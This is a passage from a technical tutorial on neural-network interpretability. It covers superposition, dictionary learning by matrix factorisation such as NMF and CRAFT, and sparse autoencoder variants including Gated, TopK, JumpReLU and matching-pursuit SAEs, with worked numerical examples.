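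Later experiments suggest that the choice of loss function matters when neurons have to compute something as well as store it. Shi and colleagues describe networks with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that such a network did better than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues showed in 2026 that this advantage disappeared once they removed an accidental mixing of the inputs from the task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the corrected task and found that it handled half of the inputs and dropped the others when the loss was squared error. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network spread each input over five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 inputs.

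### Other reasons for mixed neurons

Superposition makes mixed neurons unavoidable, but they can also arise without it. The simplest example is a distributed code with no more patterns than neurons, like the three-neuron code in the opening section, where a change of axes undoes the mixing. Counting mixed neurons can't distinguish such a code from superposition.

Mixed neurons can also be an accident of training. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, studied networks wide enough to give every pattern its own neuron. Random starting weights can make one neuron the best starting point for several patterns. If training then rewards sparse activity or adds certain kinds of noise, each pattern tends to stay with that neuron, even though others are free. If 100 patterns each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, we should expect about five of the 4,950 pairs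 of patterns to share a neuron, while at least 900 neurons would have no pattern. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified models and also observed it in trained ones.

Some neurons may appear to mix patterns because of how researchers define a pattern. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of superposition in language models confuse mixed meanings with shared words. A neuron that is active for "bank" in texts about both money and rivers may simply respond to the word. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) has a similar problem. It finds that the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that respond most strongly to positive film reviews overlap by more than 60% with the 30% that respond most strongly to negative ones. The paper treats this as a sign of polysemanticity, but a neuron for film vocabulary would belong to both sets, since all the reviews are about films.

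A more radical alternative, proposed in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), is that directions are the wrong units. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and the boundary between these states divides the space of activation vectors in two. Together, the boundaries of all the later neurons divide it into a huge number of regions, called polytopes. Within each region, the rest of the network is a single linear map plus a constant, so a direction could mean one thing in one region and something else in another. When Black and colleagues multiplied the activation vector for a picture of a cougar by a large enough number, the network classified it as a cheetah, although the vector's direction hadn't changed.

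"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" tested the idea on InceptionV1 and GPT-2. Most clusters of nearby activation vectors had a single recognisable meaning, and clustering also worked using only a record of which neurons were on. Region boundaries were slightly denser between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class, and the difference grew in later layers. The paper also predicted that enlarging an activation vector would change the predicted class where boundaries were dense. This prediction largely failed, because the class often changed where there were few boundaries.

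Their results also gave some support to using directions. In a layer of GPT-2, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, a form of dictionary learning, to find 64 directions, which had largely single meanings across many regions. Another drawback of clusters is that a picture of a dog beside a car belongs to only one, whereas a sum of directions can describe the dog and the car separately. Black and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how to break regions down into independent parts, or whether the approach was worth its complexity.

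The two accounts also overlap. In the 120-degree example, the ReLU divides the plane into regions according to which readings are positive, and the scheme depends on those cut-offs to remove interference. Superposition therefore needs both nonlinear boundaries and directions that keep their meanings across them.

### Evidence from trained networks

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in the Pythia language models. According to Shi and colleagues, single neurons in early layers responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. Adding the activity of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from other word combinations. This result fits both superposition and the three-neuron code, where a weighted sum of mixed neurons recovers fur exactly. Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the patterns outnumbered the neurons.

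Patterns are easier to count at the final step of a language model, which scores every possible next token. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, so the token directions can't all be at right angles. Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted from a toy model that interference between such directions would make the loss fall in proportion to 1/*m* as the width *m* grows. In open language models, they measured an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But tokens are the model's outputs, and Liu and colleagues did not measure the intermediate layers that dictionary learning usually targets. Something other than interference could also make the loss fall at this rate.

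Other evidence comes from how networks respond to disturbances. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that large language models correct errors in individual patterns, which would help a network compute with overlapping directions. Interference could also explain adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that cause a network to make mistakes, because such a change could activate many overlapping patterns at once. Shi and colleagues describe one set of artificial tasks in which all 1,000 attacks failed when the layer was wide enough to give every class its own dimension. Studies of ordinary image networks are less clear. One found signs of fewer patterns per dimension in more robust networks, while another found that the number of patterns could rise with robustness.

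The most direct evidence for superposition would be a list of more patterns than the layer has neurons, and a demonstration that one method can read all of them accurately. Shi and colleagues found no such evidence for any trained network they surveyed. They consider it an open question whether superposition is a true description of trained networks or only a useful one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise calls superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact." Dictionaries with millions of elements don't settle the question, because researchers choose the number of elements before training.

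### When a change of axes is enough

The explanations for mixed neurons require different dictionaries. In a layer with *m* neurons, *m* well-chosen axes can separate the patterns if they lie along independent directions, but not if there are more than *m* of them. In the 120-degree example, if we use fur and wheels as the two axes, lettering has the coordinates (−1, −1), so a picture containing only lettering looks like one with negative amounts of fur and wheels. Adding a third element for lettering lets us represent it with a single positive coefficient.

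| Origin of mixed neurons | Dictionary needed |
|---|---|
| Distributed code without superposition | As many elements as neurons, or fewer |
| Accident of training | Usually no more elements than neurons |
| Superposition | More elements than neurons |
| Meanings that depend on the region | Different directions for different regions |

Accidental mixing can put two patterns on one neuron alone, with opposite signs. The patterns then lie on the same line, so no change of axes can separate them. The dictionary needs one element for each direction along that line, even though other neurons are idle. The total number of elements can still be no greater than the number of neurons.

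More than one of these origins may apply within the same layer, and according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. Good results from an overcomplete dictionary can't show this, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, dictionary learning can find interpretable patterns even where there is no superposition. Testing whether the extra elements help is more informative. Yıldırım (2026) did this in a transformer that forecasts time series. Large parts of the expanded dictionary stayed inactive, and widening it changed forecasting performance by only 0.214% on average. Yıldırım concluded that this network doesn't need superposition to forecast well. The study covers one layer of one model, and language has many more rare patterns than most time series, so the result could differ for language models.

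## Learning a dictionary by matrix factorisation

Whether a layer needs extra elements or only better axes, dictionary learning has to find the directions from the activation vectors alone. A researcher runs *n* inputs through the network and stacks the activation vectors of one layer, which has *p* neurons, as the rows of a matrix A. The task is to find two matrices whose product comes close to A:

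A ≈ ZD<sup>T</sup>

Each of the *k* columns of D is a dictionary element, and its *p* entries are the element's weights on the neurons. Each row of Z contains the coefficients for one input. Multiplying a row of Z by D<sup>T</sup> gives a sum of the dictionary elements, weighted by those coefficients, that approximates the input's activation vector. In sparse dictionary learning, most of the coefficients in each row should also be zero.

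### The objective and how to minimise it

Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, use a standard objective that trades accuracy against sparsity. In the notation above, the problem is to choose Z and D to minimise

½‖A − ZD<sup>T</sup>‖<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ |z<sub>ij</sub>|,

where no element may be longer than 1. The left-hand term is half the sum of the squared errors over all inputs and neurons. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of all the coefficients, and λ sets how heavily they count. Without the limit on length, we could double every element and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty and leave the product unchanged. Repeating this would make the penalty vanish.

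Penalising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values is easier to work with than penalising the number of non-zero coefficients, and it still produces exact zeros. For a single element of length 1, let *c* be the projection of an activation vector onto it. The best coefficient is *c* − λ if *c* is above λ, *c* + λ if *c* is below −λ, and zero in between. With λ = 0.5, a projection of 2 gives a coefficient of 1.5, and a projection of 0.3 gives zero. The penalty removes weak matches but also makes the remaining coefficients too small. Mairal and colleagues note that no formula links λ to the number of non-zero coefficients. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that limits this number directly.

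In the three-neuron layer, the penalty is lower for the pattern directions than for the neurons. For a picture with one unit of fur, the neurons' coefficients add up to 2, while the fur direction, scaled to length 1, has a single coefficient of √2, or about 1.41.

Finding Z and D together is hard because the objective isn't convex. It can have local minima, where no small change helps but a better solution exists elsewhere. If we hold either matrix fixed, however, the problem of finding the other is convex, so every local minimum is as good as any other solution. Algorithms therefore alternate between two steps:

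1. Hold D fixed and find the best coefficients for each input.
2. Hold Z fixed and improve the elements.

When there is a limit on the number of coefficients, a simple method for step 1 is matching pursuit. It takes the element that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that element's contribution, and repeats with what is left. For step 2, Mairal and colleagues update one element at a time. If **r**<sub>i</sub> is the current error on input *i*, their rule amounts to

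**d**<sub>j</sub> ← **d**<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>ij</sub>**r**<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>ij</sub><sup>2</sup>,

after which they shorten the element if it is longer than 1. Each element moves towards whatever is still missing from the inputs that use it. Their algorithm reads one input at a time and keeps running totals, so it can handle millions of inputs. In a typical problem, they have 100,000 image patches of 100 pixels and 200 elements, about ten of which are active for each patch.

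Alternation is not guaranteed to reach the best solution. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) points out that k-means, a common clustering method, has the same problem.

### From photographs to activation vectors

The method comes from research on vision. Each simple cell in the primary visual cortex responds to edges at a particular position, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether sparseness could explain this. They described each patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of small images, and minimised the squared error plus a penalty on the weights. They tried three penalties, including the sum of absolute values, and got similar results.

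They began with artificial pictures made from known components. The algorithm recovered these components, even those not at right angles to one another. They then trained 192 elements on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most elements had become small, oriented bars and edges, much like the patterns simple cells respond to. The match was approximate, as the elements were about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice for simple cells. Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions of greatest variance, produced elements that spread over the whole patch.

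Olshausen and Field could check their elements against recordings from the cortex, but researchers who factorise a network's activations have no independent measurement of what the elements should be.

The same method can be applied to a network by making the rows of A activation vectors instead of pixels. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, trace early work of this kind to word embeddings. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to several sets of embeddings and asked people to spot the word that didn't belong in a group. Average accuracy was 57% for the original coordinates and 71% for the sparse ones. This is only weak evidence against using single neurons as a basis for interpretation, because word embeddings have no privileged basis. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to activations from all the layers of BERT,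 a transformer language model.

People can look at an element learned from photographs because it is itself a picture. An element learned from activations is a list of weights on neurons, so researchers usually interpret it through the inputs on which it has the highest coefficients. These inputs can mislead researchers in the same way as a neuron's maximally activating examples.

### One factorisation under different constraints

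In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed that several methods for finding patterns in image networks minimise ‖A − ZD<sup>T</sup>‖<sup>2</sup> and differ only in the constraints they place on Z and D.

| Method | Constraint | What an element becomes |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each input uses one element, with coefficient 1 | The centre of a cluster of activation vectors |
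| PCA | Elements are at right angles | A direction of high variance, with weights of either sign |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative weights or coefficients | A part that can only add to the others |
| Sparse coding | Few or small coefficients | A direction that is useful for some inputs and unused for most |

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) adds archetypal analysis, which requires every dictionary element to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. This keeps the elements within the range of the data.

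A small example shows how much the constraint matters. Suppose the three-neuron layer's activations are (1, 1, 0) for a picture of fur, (0, 1, 1) for a picture of wheels, and (1, 2, 1) for a picture of both. To learn two elements, k-means has to put two of these pictures in the same cluster. If it groups the picture of both with the fur picture, the cluster's centre is (1, 1.5, 0.5), which is fur plus half a unit of wheels.

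As *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) notes, PCA solves the factorisation when there is no sparsity penalty. If we don't subtract the mean first, PCA's dictionary elements point along (1, 2, 1), which is fur plus wheels, and (1, 0, −1), which is fur minus wheels. Together they rebuild all three pictures perfectly, but neither matches the fur or wheels pattern alone, and the fur picture needs half a unit of each.

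Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out that PCA can also miss a pattern that appears in every picture, such as a dog's head in pictures of dogs, because such a pattern adds little variance. PCA can produce negative values too, although a ReLU never outputs them.

One study compared k-means, PCA and NMF on the next-to-last layer of three image networks, using pictures from ten classes. In ResNet50, the relative error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. The share of zero coefficients was 0% for PCA, 44% for NMF and 95% for k-means. Dictionary elements also changed much less between subsets of the pictures with NMF and k-means than with PCA. NMF was therefore sparser and more stable than PCA and only slightly less accurate, but all three methods left large errors. An element can be easy to recognise even when the dictionary as a whole misses much of the layer's content.

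### NMF by hand

In NMF there is no sparsity penalty, only the requirement that Z and D contain no negative numbers. We can hold one matrix fixed and solve for the other, as before. For a single coefficient, with everything else fixed, the solution is

z<sub>ij</sub> ← max(0, **e**·**d**<sub>j</sub> / **d**<sub>j</sub>·**d**<sub>j</sub>),

where **e** is the part of activation vector *i* that the other elements leave unexplained. The rule for an element's weight on a neuron has the same form, with the roles of Z and D exchanged.

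Suppose we start with neurons 1 and 2 as the two elements, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The best coefficients are (1, 1) for the fur picture, (0, 1) for the wheels picture and (1, 2) for the picture of both. Neither element uses neuron 3, so we reconstruct its values of 0, 1 and 1 as 0, and the squared error is 2.

We hold these coefficients fixed and update the elements. Their weights on neurons 1 and 2 are already right. NMF does not allow negative weights. If it did, we could match neuron 3 exactly by giving it a weight of −1 in element 1 and 1 in element 2. Element 1 would then be (1, 0, −1), or fur minus wheels, and element 2 would be wheels. The error would be zero, but we would describe a fur picture as "wheels, plus fur minus wheels". The best permitted weight on neuron 3 is 0 for element 1 and (0×1 + 1×1 + 1×2) / (1<sup>2</sup> + 1<sup>2</sup> + 2<sup>2</sup>) = 0.5 for element 2. Further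 rounds, each of which updates the coefficients and then the elements, give the following.

| Elements after | Element 1 | Element 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Round 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Round 2 | (1, 0.33, 0) | (0, 0.83, 0.53) | 0.32 |
| Round 3 | (0.95, 0.57, 0) | (0.01, 0.72, 0.55) | 0.15 |

The elements are moving towards the directions of fur, (1, 1, 0), and wheels, (0, 1, 1). Apart from their order and length, these are the only two non-negative elements that fit the three pictures exactly. Any two elements that fit must be combinations of fur and wheels. A negative amount of fur would give an element a negative weight on neuron 1, and a negative amount of wheels would do the same on neuron 3. Elements that mixed positive amounts of both could not rebuild the pictures of fur alone or wheels alone.

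The example also shows why non-negativity tends to produce parts and sparse codes. Each element used to rebuild an activation vector adds its own weights to the result, and no other element can cancel them. Neuron 3 has zero activation for the fur picture, so in an exact factorisation, any element active for that picture must have zero weight on neuron 3. A ReLU sets many activations to zero, and each zero rules out, for that picture, every element with weight on that neuron. This is only a tendency when the factorisation is approximate, and in ResNet50 more than half of the coefficients were still non-zero.

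NMF succeeded here partly because it had only two elements for three neurons. With at least as many elements as neurons, it could return the neurons of any ReLU layer unchanged, because their activations are non-negative and can serve as coefficients that reconstruct the data exactly. To make NMF favour other directions, we have to use fewer elements than neurons or add a sparsity penalty.

### CRAFT

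CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization; Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses NMF to explain the decisions of image classifiers. It starts with all the images that the network assigns to one class, including those it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain what the network does rather than how people labelled the images. It then cuts random crops from these images and enlarges them to the network's normal input size. An earlier method, ACE, cut out segments and filled in the rest with a constant value, which could introduce artefacts. Crops are a more natural input because many networks are already trained on them.

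CRAFT runs each crop through the network and records a layer's activations after the ReLU. In a convolutional network, it averages each channel over all positions, so every crop gives one vector. NMF then factorises the matrix of these vectors. Its solver alternates between Z and D, as in the example above, although it uses a different algorithm for each half. To show what a dictionary element responds to, CRAFT displays the crops with the highest coefficients for that element. For a new image, it keeps the dictionary fixed and solves only for the coefficients.

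CRAFT can also show where in an image a pattern appears. This requires calculating how each coefficient changes when a pixel changes, but the coefficients come from solving a minimisation problem rather than from a simple formula. CRAFT therefore uses implicit differentiation, which gives the change in the coefficients needed to keep the solution optimal after a small change in the activations. In the small example, with fur and wheels as the only elements and both present, the optimal fur coefficient is (2a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> − a<sub>3</sub>) / 3. A small increase in neuron 1's activation raises the coefficient by two thirds as much, and the same increase in neuron 3's lowers it by one third as much. CRAFT combines rates like these with the network's gradients to trace the coefficient back to the pixels. A simpler option is to cover parts of the image and see where the coefficient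 falls.

CRAFT also estimates how important each element is for the network's decision. It multiplies the coefficients by random numbers M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub>, … between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation vector and passes it through the rest of the network. It then computes the total Sobol index of element *i*,

S<sub>i</sub> = E[Var(Y | all M except M<sub>i</sub>)] / Var(Y),

where Y is the network's output. This is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when only element *i* varies. If the output were M<sub>1</sub> + M<sub>2</sub>, each element would have an index of 1/2. If it were M<sub>1</sub>M<sub>2</sub>, so that each element mattered only when the other was present, each index would be 4/7. The two add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

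Fel, Picard and colleagues tested the ranking on more than 100,000 images by adding or removing the most important elements first. The network's output changed faster when they ranked elements by Sobol index than when they used TCAV, an older score based on gradients. However, these tests start from the rebuilt activation vector, so they measure how much an element matters within the NMF approximation and can't detect the influence of anything the approximation leaves out.

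In one of their examples, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The researchers called the two most influential elements "dirt" and "ski pants". These labels suggest that the network had learned to associate shovels with people clearing snow, and responded to the astronaut's trousers in the same way. The labels are the researchers' interpretation of the crops, but the explanation is specific enough to test on other pictures.

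Some elements are hard to interpret because later layers tend to merge the patterns of a class. For such an element, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, which can split the element into several more specific ones. The "recursive" in the method's name refers to this step.

### Limits of the method

NMF requires non-negative activations. This suits channels and MLP neurons after a ReLU, but not the residual stream, which contains negative values. Even in ResNet50, Colin and colleagues had to replace some neurons at the outputs of convolutions with their counterparts in the next layer, where a ReLU follows. They still preferred NMF to sparse autoencoders because autoencoders can learn dictionary elements with negative weights, which point in directions that no activation vector can take after a ReLU.

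The dictionaries are also small. CRAFT's experiments used 25 elements per class, far fewer than the number of neurons in a typical late layer. Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out that the dictionaries for all classes combined usually have more elements than the layer has neurons, as superposition would require. But because CRAFT fits each class separately, two classes can learn slightly different elements for grass, and the combined dictionary may contain many such near-copies.

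The choice of images also affects the result. If fur and wheels always appeared together in equal amounts, NMF could rebuild every picture with a single element, (1, 2, 1), without separating them. For the class "chain saw", CRAFT found elements that seem to represent the engine and the blade, but also human heads, jeans and vegetation. The crops that illustrate these elements all come from images that the network classified as chain saws. An element that looks like jeans in those images might respond to something else in other classes. A comparison with neurons is therefore fair only if the images for both come from the same range of classes.

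According to Costa and colleagues, the main bottleneck in classical dictionary learning is that the algorithm has to solve for the coefficients repeatedly, usually over many iterations each time. With billions of tokens and tens of thousands of dictionary elements, this takes a great deal of computation. Sparse autoencoders avoid these repeated iterations by training an encoder to estimate all the coefficients in one step.

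## Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts an activation vector into coefficients, one for each dictionary element, and the decoder adds up the elements, each multiplied by its coefficient, to rebuild the vector. The encoder's weights are the same for every input, so finding the coefficients takes only a matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear function.

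In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied to a small language model, the coefficients **z** and the rebuilt vector **â** for an activation vector **a** are

**z** = ReLU(W(**a** − **b**) + **c**)

**â** = D**z** + **b**.

The columns of D are the dictionary elements, as before. Each row of W contains the weights that detect one element, **c** raises or lowers each element's reading, and **b** is a constant offset. Training adjusts all four to minimise

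‖**a** − **â**‖<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ z<sub>j</sub>,

averaged over many activation vectors. Apart from the missing factor of ½, this is the objective of classical sparse coding. The difference is that the coefficients must come from the encoder and can't be negative. The elements' length again has to be limited, so training rescales the columns of D to length 1 after each update.

### One vector through the encoder

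In the three-neuron layer, the elements, scaled to length 1, are (0.71, 0.71, 0) for fur, (0, 0.71, 0.71) for wheels and (0.71, 0, 0.71) for lettering. Suppose **b** is zero, every entry of **c** is −0.2, and the encoder's weights are (0.71, 0.71, −0.71) for fur, (−0.71, 0.71, 0.71) for wheels and (0.71, −0.71, 0.71) for lettering. The picture of a dog beside a car has the activation vector (1, 2, 1).

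| Step | Fur | Wheels | Lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the neurons | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| After adding −0.2 | 1.21 | 1.21 | −0.2 |
| After the ReLU | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0 |

The decoder adds 1.21 times the fur element to 1.21 times the wheels element and gets (0.86, 1.72, 0.86). The proportions are right, but the vector is too short.

The encoder's weights for detecting fur differ from the weights in the fur element. The encoder's negative weight on neuron 3 cancels what wheels and lettering contribute to the other two neurons. If the encoder used the elements' own weights, lettering would have a weighted sum of 1.41 even though the picture contains none. The cancellation is perfect because there are only three elements for three neurons. When there are more elements than neurons, no choice of weights can cancel every overlap, so the encoder's cut-offs have to remove the remaining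 interference.

### Training in practice

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They had tried several classical methods, but an SAE could handle this much data. They thought more data made the dictionary elements sharper and easier to interpret.

Most later projects use other parts of the network. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took vectors from the residual stream of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used three places in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models: the outputs of the attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens), the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after it. The choice affects what an SAE can show about neurons. Bricken and colleagues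 compared their dictionaries with MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis. It is much easier for a dictionary to improve on single coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

A dictionary's width is its number of elements. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 256 times the number of neurons. Wider dictionaries need more data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6, so doubling the width required about 50% more tokens. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found that their SAEs, most with more than 100,000 elements, improved little after just over a billion tokens. They shuffled the activation vectors because vectors from the same text are highly correlated.

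Activation vectors with unusually large norms, which often occur at the first token of a text, can destabilise SAE training because their squared errors are so large. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, filters out these vectors.

Another common problem is dead elements, which stop activating. If an element's reading is negative for every input, the ReLU always outputs zero. Small changes to the encoder's weights then have no effect on the loss, so ordinary training can't revive the element. Gao and colleagues counted an element as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% of elements died without preventive measures. The problem is also hard to predict. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained two standard SAEs on one layer of Gemma-7B with the same width and learning rate. Only 3% of the elements were alive with λ at 0.00003, compared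 with more than 99% at 0.00007.

Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of dead elements to match activation vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues instead initialized the encoder weights to equal the dictionary elements, and added a loss term that trains dead elements to predict the live elements' reconstruction error. With both measures, only 7% of the elements in their largest SAE were dead.

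### Shrinkage and its remedies

As in classical sparse coding, the penalty favours coefficients that are too small, a bias called shrinkage. In the worked example, the encoder gave 1.21 where the correct coefficient was 1.41. If λ is 0.6, the encoder's answer has a lower total loss (1.58) than the correct coefficients (1.70). Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the sparsest standard SAE at one layer of Gemma-7B produced vectors so short that the best correction was to multiply them by about 1.3.

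The penalty has this effect because one number does two jobs. It determines whether an element is active, which is where we want sparsity, and also how much of the element to add. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' Gated SAE separates the two. It computes a gate reading **g** and a magnitude reading **m**:

**g** = W<sub>g</sub>(**a** − **b**) + **c**<sub>g</sub>, **m** = W<sub>m</sub>(**a** − **b**) + **c**<sub>m</sub>

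z<sub>j</sub> = ReLU(m<sub>j</sub>) if g<sub>j</sub> > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Each row of W<sub>m</sub> is the matching row of W<sub>g</sub> multiplied by a positive number, so the second reading adds few parameters. The penalty is λ Σ ReLU(g<sub>j</sub>), which does not penalize the magnitudes. In the example, the gate reading for fur could stay at 1.21 while the magnitude reading was 1.41. Because the gate is a step function, the reconstruction error provides no gradient for training the gate. The loss therefore has a third term, the squared error from reconstructing **a** with ReLU(**g**) as the coefficients and a frozen copy of the decoder.

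Gao and colleagues' TopK SAE removes the penalty altogether. It keeps the *k* largest readings and sets the rest to zero:

**z** = TopK(W(**a** − **b**)).

The loss is then just the squared error, so no penalty shrinks the coefficients. Researchers can also set L0, the number of elements active on an input, directly instead of finding a suitable λ by trial and error. But the SAE has to use *k* elements for every token, however simple or complicated the token is, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge is probably not ideal.

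BatchTopK, which Shi and colleagues describe in their survey, relaxes this by choosing across a batch of *n* inputs. If u<sub>ij</sub> is the reading of element *j* on input *i*,

z<sub>ij</sub> = u<sub>ij</sub> if it is among the *nk* largest readings in the batch, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two inputs have readings of (2.0, 1.5, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.1), and *k* is 2. TopK keeps the two largest readings for each input, including the 0.2. BatchTopK keeps the four largest across both inputs, three from the first and one from the second.

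With either rule, whether an element is active depends on the readings of other elements. A JumpReLU SAE instead learns a threshold θ<sub>j</sub> for each element:

z<sub>j</sub> = u<sub>j</sub> if u<sub>j</sub> > θ<sub>j</sub>, and 0 otherwise.

With every threshold at 0.5, a JumpReLU SAE would select the same elements as BatchTopK in this example. The penalty is λ times the number of active elements (L0), regardless of their coefficients, so it doesn't cause shrinkage. L0 changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so training has to use an approximate gradient. McDougall and colleagues replace the penalty with one proportional to (L0 − L\*)<sup>2</sup>, which pulls L0 towards a target L\*. A Gated SAE with shared weights is a JumpReLU SAE trained with a different loss.

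### Variants that change the dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs address a fault that remains even when the coefficients are accurate. An element for "fur and wheels together" can represent the dog beside the car with one active element instead of two. Sparsity therefore rewards narrow elements that take over some of the inputs of more general ones. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its elements in a fixed order and trains several nested dictionaries at once, with the loss

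Σ<sub>m</sub> ‖**a** − **b** − (z<sub>1</sub>**d**<sub>1</sub> + … + z<sub>m</sub>**d**<sub>m</sub>)‖<sup>2</sup>,

where *m* takes a few increasing values up to the full width. The earliest elements have to rebuild the vector without help from later ones, so they have to stay general. According to Shi and colleagues, this design explained two percentage points less of the variance than a comparable SAE in Gemma 2 2B, but it greatly reduced one form of the fault.

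Archetypal SAEs aim at stability. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can learn different dictionaries. An archetypal SAE borrows the constraint of archetypal analysis and requires every element to be a weighted average of real activation vectors:

**d**<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>**a**<sub>i</sub>, with w<sub>ij</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> = 1.

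Requiring each dictionary element to be an average of activation vectors narrows the set of dictionaries that training can produce. It also answers Colin and colleagues' objection that SAEs can learn elements with directions that no activation vector can have, because an average of non-negative vectors is also non-negative. However, an element can't represent a pattern on its own if that pattern always occurs alongside others in the data.

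### Better reconstruction and interpretability

Researchers usually compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. By this measure, the variants clearly improve on standard SAEs. At many of the places Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested in three language models, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active elements as standard SAEs to reconstruct activations equally well. To make the compute comparable, they gave the standard SAEs 50% more elements. Correcting the shrinkage of a trained standard SAE achieved only a small part of this gain, so the Gated SAEs must also have learned better directions.

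This is an engineering result about compression, and it doesn't show whether people can understand the elements. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an infinite dictionary with one element for every possible direction could reconstruct any vector perfectly with a single active element, but we would learn nothing from it about how the layer is organised.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested interpretability separately by asking people to rate randomly chosen elements from Gated and standard SAEs. Five raters judged 150 elements from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters didn't know which kind of SAE an element came from. They looked for an explanation of each element's behaviour, especially on the inputs that activated it most, and then answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable.

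If "yes" counts as 2, "maybe" as 1 and "no" as 0, the Gated elements scored 0.13 higher on average. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26, and the one-sided test gave p = 0.060. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated elements were at least comparable to standard ones, but not that they were definitely more interpretable. The study was small and could have missed a modest improvement, but a large gain in reconstruction came with at most a slight gain in the ratings. The study didn't include neurons, so it doesn't show whether either kind of element is easier to interpret than a neuron.

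### What a single encoding step gives up

According to Costa and colleagues, a single step is guaranteed to find the right elements only if the elements barely overlap. Consider a layer with two neurons and three elements: fur (1, 0), whiskers (0.8, 0.6) and wheels (0, 1). A picture with two units of fur and half a unit of wheels has the activation vector (2, 0.5). If the encoder uses the elements' own weights, the readings are 2 for fur, 1.9 for whiskers and 0.5 for wheels. TopK with *k* = 2 keeps fur and whiskers and rebuilds the vector as (3.52, 1.14).

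Matching pursuit also chooses fur first, with a coefficient of 2, but then subtracts fur's contribution from the vector, leaving (0, 0.5). The readings are now 0 for fur, 0.3 for whiskers and 0.5 for wheels, so it chooses wheels next and rebuilds the vector exactly. A trained encoder can reduce this kind of mistake by learning its own weights, but it can't choose each element based on what the earlier ones left unexplained.

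Costa and colleagues built MP-SAE, an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit for a fixed number of rounds. On handwritten digits, it reconstructed better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at every level of sparsity they tried, with about half the parameters. With ten active elements, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. It also reconstructed activations from four large vision models better than the ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs did. Its dictionary elements overlapped more than the other SAEs' did, but the ones it used for any single input overlapped less. On the digits, it tended to start with an element resembling a whole digit and then add individual pen strokes.

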